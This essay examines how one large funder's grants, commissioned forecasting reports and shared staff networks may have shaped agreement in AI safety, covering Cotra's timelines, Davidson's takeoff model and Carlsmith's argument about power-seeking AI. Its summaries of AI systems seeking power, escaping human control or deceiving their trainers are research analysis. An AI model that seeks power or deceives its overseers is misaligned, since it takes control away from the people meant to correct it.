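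A related argument arose in 2024 over Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. The grantmaker said this should not affect people's plans much, because other donors had millions of dollars available and the shortage was of good projects. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do this work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. Both could be right, because a funder that has spent years building up one part of a field will get fewer strong applicants from the rest of it, and can honestly report a shortage of good projects there.

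### Critics who keep quiet

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing methods for studying existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse) were not yet adequate and might increase harm. They criticised the "techno-utopian approach", as they called it, which they considered by far the most influential in the field.

In the companion post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer and Kemp described their attempts to publish the paper. More than 20 people reviewed drafts, and many responded generously. But according to the post, others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that criticising central figures would cost them funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and they did not know whether the fears about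 funding were justified. Among other reforms, they wanted effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies and pay for critical work.

Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism. One grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had said funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". A commenter about to start work there pointed out that one author's research institute had received steady grants, while the other's did not appear in Open Philanthropy's database and so had nothing to lose.

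One of the two authors largely accepted this. They had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found the answers unconvincing, and the author's experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. The author thought Open Philanthropy might well be behaving perfectly while researchers lower in the hierarchy harmed others by assuming it would not.

Cremer and Kemp provide good first-hand evidence that some influential people feared retaliation, but no evidence that a funder retaliated. Even if the fear is mistaken, it can distort outsiders' impression of what researchers believe. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers reject a claim and 20 of those keep quiet, while everyone who accepts it speaks freely. Outsiders will hear 70 researchers support the claim and 10 oppose it, and will think that about 88% of the field accepts it instead of 70%.

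Some of the hostility may have been a reaction to the paper itself. One commenter called it poorly argued, saying it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments. The commenter did not think this paper justified cutting anyone's funding, but argued that people who consistently argue badly should eventually lose theirs. Another replied that judgments of quality are hard to separate from disagreement with the conclusions. Funders cannot avoid this problem, because they have to judge quality and will find arguments for their own views easier to follow.

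There is less evidence that Open Philanthropy discouraged advocacy. One commenter on LessWrong had heard a few people complain that it made public advocacy for AI safety policies harder because it feared the effect on Anthropic, but the commenter named no cases.

### How good is the funder's defence?

Coefficient Giving says that it does not have "a single theory of change" for making AI go well, and that it spreads its bets across many possible futures. Berger warns against treating grantees almost like subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan. The grantmaker wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Grantees often disagreed with one another, sometimes promoting nearly opposite policies, and several regularly criticised the leading AI companies.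 A list of examples mistakenly included journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, but many other examples remained after the correction.

This is a strong answer to the charge that grantees must agree with their funder, but a weaker one to Holman and Bruner's argument, because the company in their model also lets researchers say whatever they like. Their argument depends on how much money each view receives, which a count of dissenters does not show. A funder could give small grants to 200 people who disagree with it and most of its money to a few organizations that share its outlook.

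Grantees can also disagree about methods while sharing the belief that most needs testing. The 2025 call covered 21 areas, but most addressed the danger that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. This variety makes finding a remedy for that danger more likely, but it would do little to correct the field if the main danger turned out to be something else, such as a small group using obedient AI to seize power.

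Berger argues that a funder who supports anything above a certain level of cost-effectiveness is relatively neutral between strategies. This leaves grantees more freedom than a master plan would. But estimates of cost-effectiveness depend on how soon the grantmaker expects powerful AI and how dangerous they think it will be. A ten-year programme to train government officials might look excellent to someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 and nearly useless to someone who expects it in 2029.

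### Telling influence from good selection

If Coefficient Giving is simply good at choosing, the proposals it rejects should be worse than the ones it funds. Outsiders could test this by following rejected applicants who found money elsewhere and asking reviewers to rate both groups' work without knowing who paid for it. If the rejected applicants' work is just as good but reaches different conclusions, the funder has probably been selecting for its own views.

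If researchers without Open Philanthropy's money moved into AI evaluations before the call for benchmarks, the topic probably attracted people on its merits. A later move would be harder to interpret, because the researchers may have been following what had become common practice, as cardiologists without industry money did when they adopted the method that drug companies favoured.

The best test of whether grants change researchers' topics or opinions would be a partial lottery. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that most proposals for funding lotteries first remove applications that fail a quality check. If 60 applications passed and the grantmakers could not confidently rank them, they could fund 30 by drawing lots. Only chance would separate the winners from the losers, so any later difference in their topics or opinions, beyond what luck would produce, would have to come from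 the grant. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, so it has enough applicants to try this. It would need to ask all 60 for their views on AI risk before the draw, preferably through a third party so that nobody thought their answers would affect their chances.

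## Commissioned reports that became default assumptions

Open Philanthropy also influenced the field's beliefs more directly, by paying its own staff to work out what to expect from AI and publishing the results. Its Worldview Investigations team, which Carlsmith later led, did this work. The team's slogan was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" referred to timelines, "fast" to takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it), "big" to AI's effect on economic growth, and "bad" to the risk of catastrophe.

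At an early meeting, the team agreed that a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers should still be able to follow its reasoning about AI, and either be persuaded or tell the team where it was wrong. Carlsmith compares this to GiveWell's public analyses of charities that distribute malaria nets. The team knew most people would never read the reports closely, but hoped that some would and that others would spot-check them.

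### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report of more than 200 pages on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, published a guide to her method in 2022.

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates, or anchors, of how many operations it would take to match the brain. She weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it.

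| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from brief tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
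| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from very long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. It is between a second and 17 minutes for the short-horizon anchor, and can be as long as 12 days for the medium-horizon anchor and 32 years for the long-horizon one. Cotra thought the horizon was the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

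The second step was to work out when someone could pay for the training. Cotra expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions lead to a date. The budget would be about $180 billion in 2040, close to the cap. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, that budget would buy about 5 × 10³⁰. By then, better algorithms would have cut the requirement a thousandfold, the most she allowed for this anchor, to 3 × 10³¹, about six times what the budget could buy. After that, spending would grow only as fast as the economy, but falling prices would close the gap by about 2046.

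Combining all the anchors gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. His main objection was that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is weak evidence about the other. He argued that the first AGI might use a design to which Cotra's parameters did not apply. He also cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put powerful AI about thirty years away, and suspected that the model's many adjustable inputs had allowed it to produce the usual answer.

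Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the method does not assume AI will arrive by the route it describes. He argued that if a very expensive route becomes affordable by some date, someone will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then, so the date is a "soft upper bound". He also said the method does not force a particular answer, since his own median estimate was 40 years away and some people he knew had used the same report to reach 15 years or less. He conceded that the report contained no argument that should change the minds of people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons.

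This is a good defence of the report as an upper bound, but Cotra offered 2050 as a rough central estimate, because she thought practical obstacles and a general burden of proof roughly balanced the reasons for expecting AI earlier. Most people who heard the number took it as a best guess.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecast with later events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra predicted spending and chip prices well, and AI has improved mainly through more computation, as she expected. Yudkowsky had predicted that scaling up the GPT design with the training techniques of the time would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone much further, although developers changed how they train them. Alexander found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out.

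The date was wrong because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was about 200% in the later measurements that Alexander cites. She had relied mostly on one study of image-recognition software, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no system can do yet. In the rough calculation above, the date moves from 2046 to 2032 if the computation required falls each year to a third of the previous year's level, without limit.

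Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model, less than on any other. The report therefore met the team's aim in one respect, because a distrustful reader could see which part to check. Anyone who quoted 2050 without that warning was relying on the part of the report in which Cotra had the least confidence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021, took on the "bad" hypothesis. He wanted to state the field's core argument without some of the assumptions that critics found hardest to accept, such as a sudden leap in AI abilities or AI systems that single-mindedly maximize some quantity. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

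1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
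4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky calls the calculation a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". The worry is that almost any event looks unlikely once someone divides it into enough steps. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and they may forget that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. Small changes to each step also compound. If the first five probabilities were 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, the total would be about 20% instead of 5%.

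But multiplying the premises is correct if the conditional probabilities are right, and anyone who thinks one is too low can replace it. The better criticism is that the 5% estimate looks more precise than it is. It also covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, and only before 2070.

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the draft, and Carlsmith published their reviews. The reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%, with Nate Soares of MIRI at the top. Reading the same argument closely did not bring them to Carlsmith's number, but it did show which premises they disagreed about.

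### The gap between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was about the "fast" hypothesis. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the mental work in the economy, weighted by its value in 2020, to AI that could do all of it. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary.

Davidson's central quantity is effective computation, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective computation as 20% automation. The evidence for this was thin. Comparing human and animal brains suggested a multiple of about 100, comparing successive language models suggested about 100,000, and Davidson considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

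He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap:

1. In a simple calculation, human investment in chips, algorithms and larger training runs increases effective computation by about half an order of magnitude a year. Crossing the gap takes about eight years.
2. A more careful model of that investment, with more bottlenecks, gives about 12 years.
3. AI that can already do some of the work speeds up research and economic growth. If it can do half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Cheap and plentiful AI labour could raise output as much as eightfold. Including this effect shortens the crossing to about five years.
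4. Thousands of possible combinations of inputs give a median of about three years. This is lower partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, and partly because the gap has to be small if human-level AI turns out to be easy to train.

The crossing had a 10% chance of taking less than ten months and a 10% chance of taking more than twelve years.

The main objection is that the model leaves out constraints on AI other than computation, such as shortages of training data and delays between building a system and putting it to use. Kannegieter, who studied the report in detail, gave Davidson five arguments for expecting longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged their publication. Davidson had already listed both constraints among the model's limitations, some of which he adjusted for by eye. His personal estimate kept the median of three years but widened the range to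 between about four months and 20 years. That seems a reasonable response to an incomplete model, although people were most likely to remember the median.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. But he used her estimates of how much computation training would require and followed her cautious assumption about algorithms, so his forecast partly depended on hers. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gave 2030 when the analyst John Crox put later measurements into it.

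Open Philanthropy published this earlier date only two months after ChatGPT came out, when such views had become respectable, so the timing might look suspicious. But a person heavily involved in Epoch AI's programming of the model later said that the basic argument had been in place since December 2021. Davidson had spent the following year adding features and answering feedback.

### What people took from the reports

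When Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she asked people not to share its key charts on social media, because the numbers were still changing and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The next year, Karnofsky brought the numbers to a much larger audience in "The Most Important Century", a series of blog posts arguing that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. His *Forecasting transformative AI* summarized Cotra's report for general readers and put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

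Karnofsky warned that the method had little track record and deserved less trust than models of how COVID-19 spread, for example. He thought it was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he preferred to be cautious about such a surprising claim, so he kept his own estimates close to Cotra's. Cotra had made a similar allowance for the burden of proof. Both adjustments pushed the date later. A reader who saw that Karnofsky agreed with Cotra could easily have taken his agreement as separate support for a date around 2050.

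The numbers then spread through the field's teaching and career advice. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to Cotra's release note, including two chapters of an introductory series called "AI Safety 101", a guide to the aptitudes needed for AI governance work, an estimate of how much good a career in AI safety would do, and a request for advice on preparing financially for AGI. A link doesn't prove that the writer accepted the forecast, and some of these posts criticise it. Epoch AI's guide says that the report probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, but that few people had likely read all of it.

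The people who most clearly documented how they used Cotra's report mostly adopted its framework but not its date. Daniel Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on timelines and thought everyone's forecasts should be variations on it. But when he changed the inputs in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right, he got a median of about 2030. In one discussion, a participant objected that if the model could produce either 2030 or 2050, people probably started with an intuition and chose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

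Carlsmith's framework also outlasted his probability estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to his premises, and assesses the evidence for some of them. The two lists are closely related but not identical. Researchers who use his framework can reach any probability, but they are likely to overlook the same things, such as a route to catastrophe that doesn't fit the premises.

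Other people adopted only the question of when computation will be cheap enough, which assumes that computation is the main obstacle. That assumption has held up well so far, but if it had been wrong, Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo would all have been wrong for the same reason, even though their medians ranged from 2030 to 2052.

It is less clear how far the reports guided Open Philanthropy's own grants. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative and would affect MIRI's chances of funding. In 2025 he asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT.

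Several people with inside knowledge replied. One agreed that Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020 amounted to a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, but thought this made little difference to its technical grants, because grantmakers could do more good in scenarios where AI came sooner or was more dangerous. Another believed most of the AI safety money had been aimed at such scenarios, and said most staff making these grants thought the risk was higher than Carlsmith did. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if AI were ten, five or even three years away.

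Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as passengers start heading for the lifeboats. Both sides may be partly right. If the insiders' account is accurate, Open Philanthropy did not base its grants on the published numbers, but the numbers could still have reassured outsiders who didn't know it was preparing for much earlier dates.

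One respondent had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. This person once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their view on a question, but the staff member declined to answer for fear that grantees would adapt their opinions to the funder's. The respondent thought that some communities did defer heavily to Open Philanthropy, but more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. If so, staff could have limited this deference only slightly by withholding their views in meetings, since anyone could read the reports.

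### Paying people to disagree

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays on either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. They defined AGI as AI that could quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks. The contest was a smaller successor to one run by the FTX Future Fund.

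Open Philanthropy's contest drew 135 submissions, and six winning entries shared $225,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be much higher if financial markets expected transformative AI soon. Quintin Pope disputed an argument, based on human evolution, that AI abilities will suddenly outpace attempts to control them. David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems would deceive their trainers by default at under 1%. The other winners were Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates.

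Yudkowsky complained that all the money had predictably gone to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, although events had since moved Open Philanthropy's own staff the other way. If each winner had been equally likely to argue in either direction, the chance of all six arguing in the same direction would have been about 3%. But the entries may not have been evenly split, because Open Philanthropy was already more worried about AI than most of the world, and most people challenging it would probably have argued that it was too worried. Nobody can tell whether the judges favoured one side without knowing what the other 129 entries argued.

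When asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, a staff member replied that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views much as a group. The judges had been looking for the best challenges, which are not always convincing, and other employees might have picked different winners. The contest is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to reward criticism, but it does little to show that criticism changed its views.

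According to the winners' announcement, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, about threats to humanity. They were much more skeptical of rapid AI progress than Open Philanthropy's staff. According to one participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky, they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had forecast a $1 billion run by 2025. Cotra was much closer, so deferring to the outsiders would have made Open Philanthropy's forecast on that question worse.

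## Shared staff and shared social circles

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote reports for Open Philanthropy, left in 2025 for Forethought, METR and Anthropic respectively. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher there, went to Redwood Research, and the Worldview Investigations team wound down. If those four organizations now give similar warnings about AI, some of the thinking behind those warnings began among colleagues at a single funder.

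Shared staff and social circles could lead people to agree in three ways. People who change jobs take their assumptions with them. People who hold posts at several organizations at once can influence decisions at each. People who have never worked together may share forums, training programmes, conferences and offices, where they hear the same arguments and learn which opinions others respect.

### Careers between funders, labs and governments

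Many of the best-known people in AI strategy have worked for several kinds of organization:

| Person | Posts |
|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy (2019–2025), Anthropic (from November 2025) |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy (until 2025), METR |
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy, UK AI Security Institute, Forethought (from early 2025) |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy (until April 2024), Carnegie Endowment (2024), Anthropic (from January 2025) |
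| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center, US AI Safety Institute (from April 2024), OpenAI's board (from September 2026) |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown's CSET (2019–2021), White House (2021–2022), RAND (from 2022) |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, CSET (from 2019), OpenAI's board (2021–2023) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, Resolution (from June 2026) |

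These people are prominent partly because they have held many posts, so their careers don't show how often ordinary staff move. But senior people have more influence on what an organization believes. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, for example, Cotra led her old employer's technical safety programme in 2024 and now assesses the risk of losing control of AI. She has therefore helped decide which safety research gets money and how an important evaluator thinks about that risk.

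Karnofsky's moves show how one person can contribute to agreement among institutions. At Open Philanthropy, he worked on a framework in which AI companies would watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to protections, or to pausing until the protections were ready. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he said he would continue this work at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he wrote there about commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and now helps design that policy at Anthropic. He was also an unpaid adviser to METR, which had helped develop the idea of such commitments.

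A funder's staff, a think tank, an evaluator and a lab all worked on versions of the same framework, and Karnofsky had a role at each. Others in those organizations had their own reasons for supporting it, but the four endorsements are weaker evidence than four judgments from people who had never met. Outsiders can take this into account only if they know about the connection, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had not announced Karnofsky's hiring.

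Many respondents to the February 2026 survey worried that a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and this worry has a similar history. Carlsmith recalls that much of the early thinking on AI-enabled coups happened at Open Philanthropy, though Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published it through Forethought after Davidson moved there. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, also lists concentration of power among the topics that deserve more work. Someone who heard the idea from Davidson at Forethought, from Finnveden at Redwood and again at a conference might well think three groups had reached it separately. The respondents who wanted more work on it may still have found the arguments convincing.

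In Washington, several people in these circles have worked at CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre. Matheny was its first director, and Toner directed its strategy. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI policy in federal departments, on congressional committees and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. Critics told Politico that this network was pushing lawmakers to prioritise the risk of an AI apocalypse over other concerns, and that this might benefit the leading AI companies.

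Few congressional offices had their own AI experts in 2023, so a fellow could have a lot of influence. If a fellow, a CSET researcher and a RAND researcher all gave a senator the same advice, the senator might have thought three independent sources agreed, without knowing that one funder supported all three. The shared funding does not make the advice wrong, and a senator with no fellow might have had to rely on company lobbyists.

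Irving has worked in labs, in government and at a nonprofit funded by philanthropy. He was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute until he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that looks for principled reasons to trust AI systems instead of relying mainly on tests. Its founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another nonprofit. Coefficient Giving decided to commit $160 million to Resolution within six weeks of their first conversation. Resolution says that $108 million of this is outright, that $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and that Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", and it is slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in all of 2025.

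Already knowing the applicants' work helps a funder decide that quickly. An equally good team with no history in the field would probably have needed longer to persuade the same grantmakers. Part of the money is for Resolution to make its own grants, so its leaders will also help choose whom the field supports next.

### How few movers it takes

Even a few former colleagues can make two organizations' mistakes similar. Suppose that an organization's view is the average of its staff's opinions and that everyone is equally accurate. Suppose also that people who once shared an employer have errors with a correlation of 0.6, while everyone else's errors are unrelated. If each of two organizations has n staff, of whom a came from that employer, the correlation between the organizations' errors is

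R = 0.6a² / (n + 0.6a(a − 1))

If each organization has one former colleague among its ten staff, R is 0.06, and four such organizations are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones. If each has three, R rises to about 0.4, and the four are equivalent to only 1.8. In an organization of 100 people, ten former colleagues are enough to bring R to about 0.4, because the unrelated errors of the other 90 mostly cancel out while the shared error remains.

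The 0.6 figure is only an illustration, and former colleagues may agree much less than that. But a new arrival who becomes a research director will have more influence than an average member of staff. The formula also assumes that people keep their old opinions when they move. Carlsmith expects he might not, since a company can be an echo chamber and people tend to absorb the views around them. He plans to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, but he would not rule out that something he learned at Anthropic would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. Because he published so much before joining, readers can at least compare his later writing with his views in 2025.

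People also choose employers they already agree with. In May 2024, amid a series of resignations from OpenAI over safety, Jan Leike left for what Fortune (2024) called basically the same job at Anthropic. When dissenters leave for a rival, each company becomes more uniform and differs more from the other. So agreement among Anthropic's safety staff is weak evidence about Anthropic, because people who distrusted it were less likely to join and more likely to leave.

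### Several posts at once

A director who sits on two boards can apply the same judgment when voting on each, for instance about a chief executive or a risky project, without persuading any colleague to share it. If both boards then make the same choice, their agreement may be due in large part to that director's votes.

Karnofsky once sat on OpenAI's board, and he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board when he left for Carnegie. Toner was an OpenAI director while she worked at CSET. Tasha McCauley was also an OpenAI director, and LittleSis, a public database of ties among influential people, lists her as a scientist at RAND. According to LittleSis, Allan Dafoe, who wrote the early research agenda for AI governance, went from director of GovAI to a senior strategy post at DeepMind.

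Christiano's career is the most striking recent example. According to NIST (2024), he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and launched the evaluation project that is now METR. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's new institute. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he has joined the boards of OpenAI and the nonprofit above it, and will serve on the safety committee. He still heads the Alignment Research Center. If METR, the government institute and OpenAI's safety committee all judged a new model acceptable, they might be relying partly on methods Christiano helped create.

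But directors with many ties do not always protect the company. In November 2023, Toner and McCauley were among the four OpenAI directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify, and not to treat his joining as an endorsement. Two months later, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he was arguing that labs should pause work on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

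### Forums, training and friendships

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single community whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They look at four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members spread the community's ideas to companies, universities and policy organizations as they take jobs there.

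The study helps explain how people could come to agree without a common employer. Someone might meet the argument for AI risk on LessWrong, ask 80,000 Hours for career advice, enter a contest that Open Philanthropy judges and then join a lab. At each stage the person finds that respected people already accept the argument. But the study doesn't measure how much the culture it describes changed anyone's mind. A community that had found a real danger would probably build forums and training programmes too.

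A forum's voting rules can favour agreement. On LessWrong and the EA Forum, users whose posts have won more approval can cast stronger votes, so people the community already likes have more say over what it reads. Both sites partly correct for this by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is useful and whether they agree with it, so a well-argued criticism can stay prominent even when most readers reject it.

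Training has a more lasting effect, because newcomers have fewer opinions to defend. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS alumni make up a significant share of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field, but that figure combines labs, nonprofits and governments, so we can't tell from it how many people on each side of an evaluation trained there. MATS lists Davidson as a mentor, so fellows can learn about takeoff from the person who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on it.

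Some of the ties are personal. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz thanked her in a comment for luring him to San Francisco some fourteen years earlier for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger disclosed in his annual letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Neither marriage shows that anyone made a biased decision. But it is harder to tell a friend's spouse than a stranger that their organization is doing harm, and people may avoid the subject without noticing.

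Interviewers and guests also often know the same people. Forethought, where Davidson works, interviewed Carlsmith for its podcast. The 80,000 Hours host who interviewed Irving had worked at GovAI and at the UK institute where Irving was chief scientist. A host with that background can ask better technical questions than most journalists, but may be less likely to question the premises.

Contact also has scientific benefits. Resolution argues that research moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived in a few years, they would have few chances to build on one another's work. Resolution also criticises the labs for concentrating on too few approaches, and stayed independent partly to avoid their "pull to uniformity". It hopes to keep its research varied by letting each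 research director choose directions and hire staff, though all the directors will report to Irving. This might preserve different methods, but is less likely to preserve doubts about whether superintelligence is near, since people with such doubts have little reason to join.

### Mapping the evaluators

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman mapped the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that assess AI systems. He linked the organizations to their staff's former employers, to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, and gave sources for the links. His main example is Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, who has advised OpenAI, held a fellowship at CSET, directed the AI programme at the funder Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a director and former executive of METR who was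 also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are both members of the forum.

Bak-Coleman says that the map is far from exhaustive, that the Center for Democracy and Technology is an exception to the pattern, and that he used AI extensively to build the map and may have made errors. A more serious limit is that the map doesn't show how many people have no connections. Suppose that each evaluator has 30 staff and that each person has a 5% chance of having worked for a particular funder. About 79% of the evaluators would then employ at least one of the funder's former staff, so the map would look dense even though 95% of the evaluators' staff had never worked there. Hedley's and Dattani's positions are better evidence than the number of lines on the map, because chief executives and directors can shape a whole organization.

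Williams (2026) made a broader accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day Anthropic went public. Williams argues that effective altruists have let their ties to AI companies become too close and are too willing to see AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Career moves such as Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's support the charge of closeness, but they are little evidence of whether people in the movement would welcome such a future.

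Carlsmith is a hard case for Williams. He joined Anthropic believing that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and he supports enforceable global limits until people know how to build superintelligence safely. He also thinks a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build it now. Yet he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, and he thinks the company probably does more good than harm. An opponent of AI companies could reasonably say that closeness to Anthropic has led even a severe critic to help build its product. Carlsmith would answer that rivals would build the technology anyway, and that a cautious company can do useful things that outsiders can't.

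### What the overlap can explain

Much of the movement between organizations happens simply because few people have the relevant skills. Christiano pioneered training language models on human feedback, so a government that wanted to test such models had an obvious reason to hire him. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers makes it harder to start new organizations, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. Berger has a similar problem hiring grantmakers, because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a lab, which they consider equally useful.

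Shared staff and social circles are probably common in any small, specialised field. Economists move among universities, central banks and finance ministries, and few people take this as proof that they are wrong about inflation. But this comparison is a better defence of the people in AI strategy than of their consensus. If economists who trained together make the same mistake, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of economists who reached their views independently.

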